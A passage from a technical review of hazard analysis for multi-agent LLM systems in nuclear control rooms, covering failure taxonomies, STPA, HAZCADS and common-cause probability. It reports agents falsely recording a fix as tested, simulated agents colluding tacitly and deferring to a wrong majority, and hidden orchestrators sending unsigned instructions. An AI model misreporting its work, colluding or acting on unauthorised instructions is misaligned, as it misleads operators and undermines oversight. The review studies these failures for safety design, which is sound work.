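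The supervisor's correct choice depends only on a few status fields, such as whether a plan exists and whether the operator has approved it. The supervisor also receives the conversation so far, and the researchers had noticed that its choices sometimes varied even when the fields stayed the same. They wrote three versions of its instructions. Under the strict version, the supervisor had to ignore the conversation. Under the hybrid version, it could consult the conversation only if the fields left doubt, and under the contextual version, it could use the conversation freely. The researchers tested each version with a short, clear conversation and with a longer one reconstructed from logs of earlier failures, repeating each case 150 times with identical input.

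With the short history, every choice was correct. With the long history, the supervisor still handed control back to the operator whenever it should have, but it made mistakes when the work needed to continue:

| Correct choice with the long history | Strict | Hybrid | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the approved step | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Go to the manager | 150 of 150 | 70 of 150 | 138 of 150 |

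For the step in the top row, the fields recorded both a plan and the operator's approval, but under two of the three versions the supervisor never sent the step to be carried out. The history contained text suggesting that the operator was about to step in, and Baek and colleagues conclude that this led the supervisor to wait. In a real tube rupture, the same mistake would delay a response that the operator had already approved.

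Each of the zeros comes from a single input repeated 150 times, so it shows that one history reliably caused the failure, but not how common such histories are. Baek and colleagues describe the long history as a stress test. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, and argue that the instability need not come from randomness. But the supervisor was right 70 times and wrong 80 times on identical input, so some randomness evidently remained.

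### Different names for the same failures

Several groups have compiled more general lists of failures. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) provides labels for recorded runs, such as "disobey role specification" and "information withholding". In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to agents that sort computer incidents, query logs and manage servers. They used it because engineers can tell from a benchmark score whether an agent failed, but not why. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes, and Hildebrandt derives another six for the workroom from research on conversation, teamwork and automation. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 risks.

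The lists overlap a good deal, as becomes clear when their entries are arranged by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Names used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on old information | Stale-context answer (Hildebrandt); over-adherence to initial instructions (Huang) | Argued for control rooms; observed in simulated teams |
| Information is divided or lost | Fragmented situation picture (Hildebrandt); communication failure and deficient theory of mind (Reid); information withholding (MAST) | Argued for control rooms; observed in a software task |
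| Agents agree without checking | False consensus (Hildebrandt); conformity bias (Reid); majority sway and authority deference (Huang) | Argued for control rooms; observed in simulated committees |
| Authority is unclear | Authority collision (Hildebrandt) | Argued for control rooms |
| The exchange does not reach an end | Echo loop (Hildebrandt); rejection deadlock (KAERI); non-convergence without an arbitrator (Huang) | Deadlock observed in a reactor simulator; echo loops argued |
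| Agents pursue conflicting goals | Mixed motives (Reid); tacit collusion and priority monopolisation (Huang) | Observed in simulated markets and queues |

Reid and colleagues also include two ways a group can multiply an ordinary mistake. In cascading reliability failures, one agent's error spreads as others accept and reinforce it. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same input, so a second agent's opinion gives less protection than it appears to.

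### Old, divided and lost information

The simplest timing failure is an answer based on an old context snapshot. Hildebrandt adds a less obvious one, in which an agent has stopped working but the others still treat it as present. If the alarm monitor times out and sends nothing, the coordinator may take its silence to mean that there are no new alarms. Several agents may also decide separately that they have nothing to add. Even if each decision is reasonable, the result is silence where the operators expected monitoring. Hildebrandt would have agents send an explicit "pass" message and display when each one last received information.

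KAERI's researchers recognise a similar problem in their own earlier systems. In *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) point out that equipment can become unavailable after a plan is approved but before it is carried out. Just before each step, they add one check that the equipment can carry it out and another that the step is safe in the plant's present condition. Their case study has three scenarios, in which a plan passes both checks, fails the first or fails the second. The design responds as intended in all three, but three cases are too few to show how often plans become outdated or how often the checks would miss an outdated plan.

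Agents in separate conversations can also work from different information. In Hildebrandt's example, agents discussing a procedure assume that a pump is available, while those discussing alarms have already established that it is not. Each discussion makes sense on its own, so someone has to compare them. A summary that omits the pump's status may hide the contradiction, and a summary can also erase an operator's correction. Hildebrandt recommends regular turns in which the agents reconcile their accounts.

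In one software experiment, information was lost in a handover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examines a recorded run, published with MAST, in which a planner directed other agents to fix a program's graphical interface. After seven rounds of planning, six handovers and 23 tool calls, the fix was recorded as tested, although no agent had completed an interactive test. MAST labels the run with role disobedience and information withholding, which describe how the agents reporting to the planner behaved.

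The planner had only a report that the test had passed, and reasoning more carefully about that report would not have produced the missing test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes attaching an execution record to every claim that something was tested and having the planner read that record directly. A plant has the same problem when one agent enters "pump tested" in a work package and another uses the entry to schedule work on the second pump.

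Agents may also keep following instructions after new events have made them outdated. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles kept to their assignments when they should have asked for clarification. The agents followed precise instructions and organised themselves when instructions were very vague. They performed worst when the division of work was moderately clear, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. Plant procedures are usually precise, but those written for human teams may rely on a shift supervisor to decide who does what.

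### Agreement without evidence

False consensus, in Hildebrandt's account, begins when agents adopt one another's way of describing a situation. Visible disagreement then fades before anyone has checked the evidence. A coordinator may then present two incompatible analyses as if they supported each other.

Huang and colleagues observed related effects in simulated committees, where agents discussed a decision by messaging the whole group and a moderator combined their views. The majority often pulled the outcome its way even when the moderator initially disagreed. When the researchers marked one agent as an authority in other runs, agents later in the process abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. Agents could therefore follow a mistaken majority or leader against both expert opinion and a written standard.

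Each simulation had fixed rules and an outside measure of failure. The researchers repeated every condition, changed only one aspect of the interaction, such as who could send messages to whom, and kept the agents' roles and goals the same. The interaction therefore probably caused the differences in results. Huang and colleagues describe the frequency of conformity and collusion as "non-trivial". But they designed the scenarios to bring out particular risks, and none involved a plant, so the rates they found would not apply to a control room even if it used the same models.

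They also argue that such risks cannot be predicted from any agent in isolation, but conformity can be partly predicted that way. A tester could give one agent scripted messages from several colleagues who all endorse the same wrong answer, and record how often the agent adopts it. The test would not show how often the agent's real colleagues would agree on a wrong answer, or who would speak first. In the workroom, the safety reviewer is the most exposed to pressure to conform, because its job often requires it to disagree with all the other agents.

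### Loops and conflicting goals

An echo loop starts when agents keep responding to one another although the work requires nothing more. Whether a conversation dies out depends on the size of the group as well as on each agent's tendency to reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five agents has a 20 per cent chance of replying to any message from another. A message then produces 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 replies on average, and each of those produces another 0.8. The expected length of the exchange, including the first message, is

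1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 messages.

With seven agents of the same kind, each message brings 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 replies on average, even though no individual agent has changed. The exchange may still die out early by chance, but it can also keep growing until a turn limit or a person stops it. Real agents would not reply with the same probability every time, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how a workroom would behave. Hildebrandt is concerned that the extra messages would take up the operators' attention and hide the important one.

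Agents can also work against each other because their goals differ. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Two agents could end up favouring each other's jobs while the others waited. In a simulated market, sellers kept prices high without explicit agreement. Instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop such conduct when the rules of the environment rewarded it.

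A plant has no obvious reason to let its agents compete for profit, but it could give them conflicting goals by accident, for example by rating a maintenance agent on finished jobs and an operations agent on equipment availability. The two agents would then compete for control of the same pump. Reid and colleagues include mixed motives in their list for this reason, even though they assume one organisation owns all the agents. The experiments make the danger plausible, but a market with a profit incentive resembles plant work much less than the KAERI simulator does.

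### Hidden orchestrators

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work and passes messages among the others. Users and the other agents may not know it exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) used 365 simulations to test whether this affects how agents behave. Each simulation had five agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The group had either a declared leader, a hidden orchestrator whose edits reached the other agents as unsigned policy updates, or no leader. In half of the conditions, the agents also received long ethical instructions.

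In 180 of the simulations, the agents lived together under an automated system that made increasingly coercive demands. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of the runs. The agents could speak publicly, write to a particular colleague or write a private monologue. Fukui's "dissociation index" rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words.

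With the long ethical instructions, the index was 0.98 standard deviations higher under a hidden orchestrator than under a visible leader (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 1.55). It was far higher for the orchestrators than for the agents they coordinated. In the software review, however, every group found at least one planted error under every arrangement. Fukui concludes that testing outputs alone would miss a disturbance in the agents' internal states.

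The data support a narrower conclusion, because the index measures where agents write and which words they use. Fukui told the orchestrator to work behind the scenes and said that the other agents did not know it existed, so it may have moved from public speech to private writing because of that instruction. The software test could not detect a moderate loss of quality, because every group reached the maximum score. Fukui registered his hypotheses and methods before analysing the data, but he had already finished collecting data for the first part.

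He also tried a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the software review. Over three pilot rounds of eight or nine runs each, the share of groups that found an error fell from 89 per cent to 62 and then 11 per cent. He suggests that the social exchange drew the model's attention away from the text. The sample is too small to confirm this, but the drop is a reason to repeat group tests whenever a plant switches to a cheaper model.

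For a plant, the unsigned messages are a greater concern than the dissociation index. If an instruction arrives as "policy" without an author, neither an agent nor an operator can check whether its source had the right to issue it. Hildebrandt argues that authority should depend on a message's source, age, validity and permission, and that a confident tone or a title such as "specialist" is not enough. Without such rules, an alarm agent might move from reporting alarms to diagnosing their cause, and a procedure agent might start recommending a strategy. The two agents can then give an operator conflicting advice, although neither was asked for any.

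### Would better models remove these failures?

Some of these failures are errors of competence, and others come from how the designers arranged the system. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an agent that always gives the best answer possible from its information and permissions. Such an agent would avoid the errors of competence but not the other failures. Better models should reduce the errors of competence, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

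Many observed failures are errors of competence. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gave single agents simulated aircraft emergencies in which they had to follow the procedures in the pilot's handbook. It analyses 557 failures by four models, whose success rates ranged from 12 to 59 per cent. The models missed required steps or acted against what they had just read. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max read an electrical fire warning and declared the task finished on its next turn. *TRACE*, a study of failures in longer tasks, finds that some patterns recur across model families and attributes them to weaknesses in skills such as tracking the state of a task and correcting mistakes.

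Context overwriting and verification omission probably belong in this category, as does rejection deadlock when a better planner could have repaired its plan. The KAERI supervisor is a mixed case. It made a mistake by consulting the conversation under the hybrid instructions, because the status fields were unambiguous. Under the contextual instructions, however, the designers had invited it to use misleading text. They eliminated the failure by changing the instructions while keeping the same model.

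Teams can also become less useful as models improve. *GISclaw* (2026) tested six models on geographical data analysis, each alone and as a planner–worker pair. Working as a pair raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 52.0 to 78.7 per cent. The other five models scored higher alone. GPT-5.4's average score, for example, fell from 0.75 alone to 0.71 as a pair. The gain that Cha and colleagues measured with GPT-4o might therefore shrink or reverse with a current model, but only repeating the reactor experiment could show whether it would.

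A more capable agent cannot reliably prevent timing failures on its own. In the two-train example, even an ideal test agent would release train B at 09:06 if the delayed record were its only source of information. A more capable agent might suspect that the record was out of date and ask for confirmation, but this helps only if the designers have given it a second source and permission to wait. Even then, something could change between the answer and the action. Missing information sets a similar limit, because an agent can notice a gap in a handover and ask about it but cannot recover what the sender left out from the handover itself.

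Intelligence also cannot settle who has authority. After the Überlingen collision, a rule was needed to settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. A capable agent could recognise a similar conflict in a plant and refer it to the shift supervisor. If it chose on its own which instruction to follow, a second capable agent might reasonably choose the other.

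Conflicting goals may become more dangerous as models improve. Huang and colleagues expect more capable agents to be better at exploiting their incentives and to strengthen overconfident agreement, though they also found that capable agents could partly compensate for rigid roles. For example, an agent that plans well will be better at keeping a pump available for its own department, even when another department needs it more.

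## Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

Engineers look for hazards while they can still change a design cheaply. In nuclear and chemical plants they mostly use failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees, and hazard and operability studies, all of which are decades old. Each can describe some interactions between working components, but an analyst could apply any of them competently to the two cooling trains and still miss the overlap.

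### What the older methods can represent

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. For each one, the analyst records on a worksheet how it can fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system and how staff would notice. One line for the invented plant might record that pump A does not start, that train A then delivers no water, and that train B is sufficient. Another might record that the maintenance agent skips its query to the equipment record. The release at 09:06 gets no line, because the test agent read the record and followed it. An analyst could enter the record's ten-minute delay as a failure mode. But the delay is part of the record's specification, and a worksheet that treats failures one at a time would not show two agents acting within the same ten minutes.

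A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "no cooling train in service". The analyst works down from it through AND and OR gates to basic events, and solves the tree for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the unwanted one. If each basic event has a probability, the analyst can also calculate the probability of the unwanted event. A tree can represent overlapping releases, since an AND gate can join "maintenance agent releases train A" to "test agent releases train B", and neither event has to be a failure. But the analyst has to think of the combination first. An ordinary tree also cannot represent the order of events or the time between them, which determine whether the two releases overlap.

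A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the standard method in chemical plants, needs a team and a detailed design, usually the piping drawings. The team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to quantities such as flow and temperature. It records each deviation that could matter, with its causes, consequences and safeguards. HAZOP comes closest to finding the overlap. If the team treats the equipment record as a flow of information and applies "late" to it, someone will probably ask what an agent does with a late entry. But the design allows an entry to arrive nine minutes after a release, so a team that looks only for departures from the design will miss it.

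*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident in which everything worked as designed. A US Navy pilot followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The programmers had written the aircraft's software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

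### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst looks for commands that would be hazardous in a particular situation, and then for reasons why a person or program might issue them, such as a broken component or outdated information. The invented maintenance and test agents can illustrate all four steps of the method.

The analyst begins by defining losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, such as harm to people or damage to the reactor core. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Engineers cannot control the wind that carries a radioactive release towards a town, so the release is the hazard and the wind belongs to the surroundings. For the cooling system, three hazards are enough:

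- H1: The plant has no cooling train in service.
- H2: The plant relies on a train with a defect that would stop it when needed.
- H3: A train starts while technicians are working on it.

None of these hazards mentions an agent. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because an analyst who lists "the agent gives a wrong answer" as a hazard may then look only for wrong answers. They also recommend limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H1, the plant must always keep at least one train in service, and if it has none, staff must detect this and restore one before the fuel overheats.

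The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the system's feedback loops. Each controller, whether a person or a program, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. An agent built on a language model gets this picture largely from the context snapshot. The diagram places higher authority nearer the top. In the invented plant, the planner is above the agents, who are above the technicians, and the cooling system is at the bottom.

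| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Issues the weekly work order to both agents | Equipment record, reports of finished work | The agents will keep one train in service |
| Maintenance agent | Releases train A and returns it to service | Record entry for train B, up to ten minutes old | Train B is in service |
| Test agent | Releases train B and returns it to service | Record entry for train A, up to ten minutes old | Train A is in service |
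| Technicians | Stop, open and restart the released train | Direct view of that train | An agent has checked the other train |

The table already shows a problem. Both agents control the plant's cooling, but neither receives the other's commands, and the planner above them gives no command that would separate their tasks. The problem is easy to see only because the table treats cooling as one process. If the analyst had drawn trains A and B as separate processes, each agent would have had its own loop, and the two loops would have looked unrelated.

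Parallel controllers can be useful. Leveson and Thomas note that several operators who can each abort an operation will react faster than a chain of command. However, each operator may assume that another is dealing with the problem. A line in the diagram shows that the design provides a path for a command, but the receiver may not obey it.

### Unsafe commands and their causes

In the third step, the analyst considers how each command could lead to a hazard. The controller might withhold a command when the plant needs it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Duration matters here because a release stays in force until the agent returns the train to service.

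| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The maintenance agent does not release train A when its pump needs repair and train B is in service | H2 |
| Given | The test agent releases train B while train A is out of service | H1 |
| Mistimed | The test agent releases train B for its periodic test a month late | H2 |
| Too long | The maintenance agent keeps train A out for more than the 72 hours that the rules allow, and train B may fail in the meantime | H1 |
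| Too short | The maintenance agent ends the release while technicians still have the pump open | H3 |

Leveson and Thomas require the context of an unsafe control action to describe the true state of the plant, not what the controller believes about it. The test agent's specification is faulty by this rule because it mentions only the record. The unsafe control action is releasing train B while train A is out of service, whatever the record lists. The agent must therefore never do this, but the feedback it receives does not allow it to comply.

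The last step is to work backwards from each unsafe control action to the scenarios that could produce it. The controller may have failed, followed a flawed rule, received an unsafe instruction from another controller or held a wrong process model. A correct command can also go wrong on its way to the equipment. The test agent might release train B while train A is out of service in any of these ways:

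- The maintenance agent has released train A, but the record does not show it yet.
- The record is current, but the test agent read it several minutes before it finished its answer and called the release tool.
- The work order lists both jobs for the same hour, and the test agent takes this as confirmation that someone has cleared them to run together.
- The maintenance agent has returned train A to service, but a technician left a valve closed. The record lists the train as available although no water would flow.

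A faster record would not be enough to prevent the overlap. Let *d* be the delay in the record and *g* the time between the test agent reading it and the agent's release taking effect. An entry that the agent reads at time *t* describes the plant at *t* − *d*, and the release takes effect at *t* + *g*. Train A can go out of service without the agent's knowledge during the *d* + *g* minutes in between, and reducing *d* to zero would still leave *g* minutes in which this could happen.

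Two agents can take both trains out of service even when the record is up to date. Suppose the maintenance agent reads the record at 09:00:00 and releases train A at 09:00:30, while the test agent reads it at 09:00:20 and releases train B at 09:00:50. Each agent correctly found the other train in service, but both trains are now out of service. Checking the record again just before the release would shorten the gap between reading and releasing but not eliminate it, because the other agent could still act between the check and the release.

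The constraint must therefore require every controller that can release a train to check the other train and release this one in a single step that no other release can interrupt. A lock that only one agent uses would not stop other controllers from releasing the other train. The other train must also stay reserved until this one returns to service. The small reservation program that removed the overlaps meets this constraint.

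That program is a new controller, so the analyst must repeat the steps for it. It could withhold permission that the plant needs. If the maintenance agent crashes while it holds the reservation, no one can test train B, and a measure against H1 has led to H2.

### What agents add to the analysis

Conventional control systems also have several controllers for one process, but their designers usually fix in advance what each one may command. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, study teams whose members share or exchange authority. They classified 101 interactions between controllers in the aerospace literature and defined nine forms of collaboration, such as shared authority, transfer of authority and "dynamic membership", in which controllers join or leave during operation. Systems that existed only on paper had more complex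 interactions than those in service. Kopeikin and colleagues caution that their sample does not represent all systems. It consists of aircraft and drones, so the findings apply to plant agents only by analogy.

Kopeikin and colleagues extended STPA to cover combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold the same two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to examine. A separate table covers the order in which commands start and end. For the cooling trains, the dangerous case is the test agent starting its release before the maintenance agent ends its own. Five agents with four commands each have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, so Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that groups cases and automates part of the search.

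Kopeikin's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, uses these combinations to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The two releases are an overlap. There would be a gap if both agents ignored a leaking valve between the trains because each treated it as the other's job. A transfer could go wrong if a new maintenance agent took over without learning that train A was out of service. There would be a mismatch if technicians accepted the test agent's instructions about train A while the planner expected only the maintenance agent to give them.

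In these diagrams, a controller's process model covers its collaborators as well as the equipment. The test agent's model might include the assumption that the maintenance agent never starts work before ten o'clock. An analyst who records only how each agent models the pumps would miss that assumption. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies a version of STPA to multi-drone missions in a Norwegian military certification programme, where observers recorded similar problems between operators and autonomous agents, namely poor communication, unclear roles and mismatched intent.

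Agents' roles can change without anyone updating the control structure diagram. A supplier may replace the underlying model, or staff may give an agent another tool. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most capable AI systems, lists a mismatch between safeguards and a model's actual capabilities or autonomy as one of its eight hazards. One way to catch such changes is to treat the people who make them as controllers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyzes a system whose language models call other programs, and includes data scientists' modification of those models among the commands it reviews. A plant could likewise review an update that gives a reporting agent permission to edit work orders.

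An agent can also acquire authority through the way it words its messages. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. Similarly, an alarm agent that reports "pump B is vibrating" is giving feedback. If it writes "Take train B out of service now", the message has the form of a command, and a test agent that does not check who may instruct it might comply, even though the designers never gave the alarm agent that authority.

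Leveson and Thomas think that confusing commands with feedback usually does little harm, because an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will still find the same problem when checking for missing or delayed feedback. This is reasonable for a fixed signal such as a pressure reading. But a text channel can carry a reading at one moment and an order at the next, so analysts should examine it as both command and feedback. Hildebrandt's rule that a message's authority comes from its source and permissions, not its tone, would then become a constraint on the test agent.

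### Does STPA find more hazards?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They support this claim with a general reference to workshop presentations and give no counts. They developed STPA, so they are not neutral judges of it.

A blind study gives better evidence, because an analyst who knows how an accident happened can make almost any method find it. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) conducted a blind study to see which of several methods could identify an accident involving high-pressure coolant injection, a system that pumps water into a reactor. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons where analysts did not know about a past accident, only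 STPA found its cause. This favours STPA, but finding one accident does not show what share of a plant's hazards a method finds.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion, but their designs are weaker. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and reported that it found everything in the fault tree, as well as additional design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. Kopeikin's extended method found causal factors in a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. But a second analysis can build on the first, so part of the gain may have come from analysing the system again. Teikari's 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT compares STPA with the three older methods for nuclear control systems. It uses descriptions and case examples, which help an engineer choose a method but cannot measure how much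 each one finds.

Even if more studies published scenario counts, a longer list would not necessarily mean a better analysis. In a hypothetical comparison, one team lists 300 scenarios with STPA and another lists 90 with HAZOP. If engineers judge 60 on each list to be credible, STPA has found no more credible scenarios and its list has taken longer to review. A convincing trial would give comparable teams the same design and number of hours, and have independent engineers judge the results. The present evidence supports adding STPA to the older methods when agents share a process, but not abandoning those methods.

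### HAZCADS: STPA with fault trees

EPRI also came to favour a combination of methods, because its research on digital control systems showed that no single method covered all the hazards. With Sandia National Laboratories, it produced Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), which joins STPA to fault trees. *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis* (Weglian, Riley and Gibson, 2023) likewise describes STPA as very effective at identifying what can go wrong, and its integration with fault trees as the most promising approach.

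In HAZCADS, analysts find hazardous commands with STPA and build a conventional fault tree of the plant's equipment. They then add the commands to the tree as events. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with STPA-Informed Fault Trees* explains that analysts can sort the resulting cut sets by whether they contain physical events, digital events or both.

For the invented plant, the unwanted event is that neither train can cool the fuel. If a train is unavailable whenever its pump has failed or an agent has released it, the tree has four cut sets:

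| Train A | Train B | Kind of cut set |
|---|---|---|
| Pump has failed | Pump has failed | Physical only |
| Pump has failed | Agent has released it | Mixed |
| Agent has released it | Pump has failed | Mixed |
| Agent has released it | Agent has released it | Digital only |

Analysts often delete combinations that a plant's operating rules forbid, so a conventional tree might omit the bottom row. Deleting them is safe only if something reliably enforces the rules, and the two agents do not. The mixed rows also matter, because a standby pump can have a fault that no one notices until it has to start. An agent may therefore release train A in good order while train B is already useless.

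HAZCADS was developed to address conventional digital controls and cyberattacks, which could deliberately cause the digital-only combinations. Agents can cause these combinations without an attacker. But the method fits less well with most of today's nuclear AI tools, which only supply information. For example, a summary that wrongly lists train A as available gets no fault-tree event of its own because it is not a command, although an analyst may identify it as the cause of a planner's bad decision. Some risk analysts propose adding "unsafe information flows" to fault trees to close this gap.

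### Handing control between people and machines

Small modular reactors are compact reactors that companies hope to build largely in factories. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald use STPA to examine how far a plant can be automated. Their essential criterion for a high level of automation is that control can pass between human and AI, in either direction, with acceptable risk.

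Mascherona and colleagues define five levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 2 the machine only supports decisions. At level 3 the two share control, and the person can always override the machine. At level 4 the machine runs the process under constant human supervision, and at level 5 it runs the process alone. They concentrate on levels 3 and 4, where control passes between person and machine during operation, and assume that nuclear plants will not adopt level 5.

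The hazard in this analysis is an inadequate transfer of responsibility that leads to loss of control over radiological hazards. The analysis covers seven generic commands, such as the machine's request that the human take over. The machine may make that request too late, when the process is already in a phase that only a person should control. The human may take over without knowing the plant's current state, or may start to take over and not finish. Something similar happened in 2010 at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant, where an incomplete transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual let reactor power rise excessively within about 40 seconds.

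To make the risk acceptable, Mascherona and colleagues would first use established good practice to deal with the causes that the hazard analysis reveals. They would then add safety margins and independent layers of protection against causes that the analysis missed. Where a regulator requires numbers, they would also model the probabilities. Under British law, the operator must also show that any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it was worth.

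The Arkansas event supports their view that handovers are dangerous. They also cite a 2024 article by Seth Baum for this view, but it concerns a different kind of takeover, in which AI seizes power from humanity. Their analysis uses generic diagrams, and they have not yet applied it to a real plant, though they suggest reactor start-up as a first case. They acknowledge that it does not account for unforeseen emergent behaviour.

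Mascherona and colleagues' diagrams also contain only one human and one machine, so there are two possible handovers, one in each direction. A person and five agents would have 6 × 5 = 30 if any of them could pass control to any other. More importantly, a plant could make every handover safe and still lose both cooling trains, because in that example each agent keeps control of its own train throughout. Mascherona and colleagues leave room for further criteria, and a plant with several agents needs at least one for controllers that act at the same time.

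### What an analysis can miss

The results of STPA depend on what the analysts know. If a team does not know that an agent's query and release are separate tool calls, it will probably miss the scenario in which another agent acts between them. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for the last step, intended to guide new practitioners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. The procedure should make different teams' analyses easier to compare, but it cannot supply missing knowledge of the agents' software. A plant therefore needs to include people from the agents' suppliers in the analysis, along with its own operators and technicians.

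The analysis can produce very long lists. In an invented example, five agents have four commands each, and each of the four types of unsafe control action applies to every command in three contexts. This gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 unsafe control actions, and five possible causes for each would make 1,200 scenarios. Such multiplication is typical. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail only where necessary. Because each scenario traces back to a loss, engineers can also deal with the worst losses first.

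Language models could take over some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents software that uses them for repetitive parts of the analysis, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. But such tools need their own hazard analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the developers of one tool applied STPA to it and found hazards such as a model call missing from the log, rules that changed between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. If the tool runs on the same model as the plant's agents, it may also overlook the misunderstandings that those agents are prone to.

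Critics also object that no one can prove an STPA complete. Leveson and Thomas do call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This is plausible for a given command, because a controller either gives it or withholds it, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof does not cover the control structure diagram, so if the analyst leaves out the technician who closes a valve on train B after a telephone call, no one will examine that command.

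Comparing the hazard analysis with lists from outside the project can reveal some omissions. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, identifies conditions that contribute to hazards in digital safety systems, and ways to address them, in its report RIL-1101. The six failure modes that Reid and colleagues describe could be used in the same way for agents. Neither list can show that the analysis is complete, so Mascherona and colleagues keep conservative margins and independent layers of protection even after a thorough analysis.

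STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas intend it as a worst-case method, in which an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. They argue that probabilities suit random failures, and that software and people do not fail at random. The overlap partly supports their argument, since it depends on the work order and not on a failure rate. But a licence holder with 1,200 scenarios and a limited budget has to decide which to address first, and STPA would give the same analysis of the two agents whether they disabled both trains once in ten years or 15 times a year.

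## Estimating the chance that agents fail together

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the likelihoods that STPA leaves out. An analyst estimates how often an initiating event occurs, such as an unplanned shutdown, then uses fault trees to combine the probabilities of individual failures into the probability that the safety systems fail to respond. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of accidents that start with that event.

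Suppose, with invented figures, that the reactor in the two-train plant shuts down unexpectedly once a year, and that each train has a 1 per cent chance of being unavailable each time. If the trains fail independently, both are unavailable with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the plant loses its cooling about once in 10,000 years.

This multiplication is a special case. The general rule is

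P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the last term equals P(B) only if a failure of train A makes a failure of train B no more likely. That is untrue if technicians have followed the same wrong instruction on both pumps. If every failure had such a cause, two trains would be no better than one, and the plant would lose its cooling once in 100 years.

Real plants lie between these extremes. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that giving redundancy full credit hides risks, while giving it none makes it impossible to judge which safety investments are worthwhile. The usual solution is to split the event "pump A fails" in the fault tree into a failure of pump A alone and failures it shares with other pumps. A shared failure then appears in the tree under every pump it disables.

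### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put numbers on this split. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable both components, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each component fails with probability *p*, a common cause disables both with probability β*p*. Each also fails separately with probability (1 − β)*p*, and both do so by coincidence with probability ((1 − β)*p*)². Together this gives

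P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The same formula can describe an agent and its reviewer. In an invented example, one agent drafts work packages and another checks them. The first omits a necessary caution from 1 per cent of packages, and the second has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking the omission. If their failures are independent, a faulty package gets past both with probability 0.0001. If β is 0.2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)² = 0.002064, or about 21 times as high. For a plant that issues 1,000 packages a year, the results are:

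| β | Probability that both fail | Faulty packages issued a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 2.1 |
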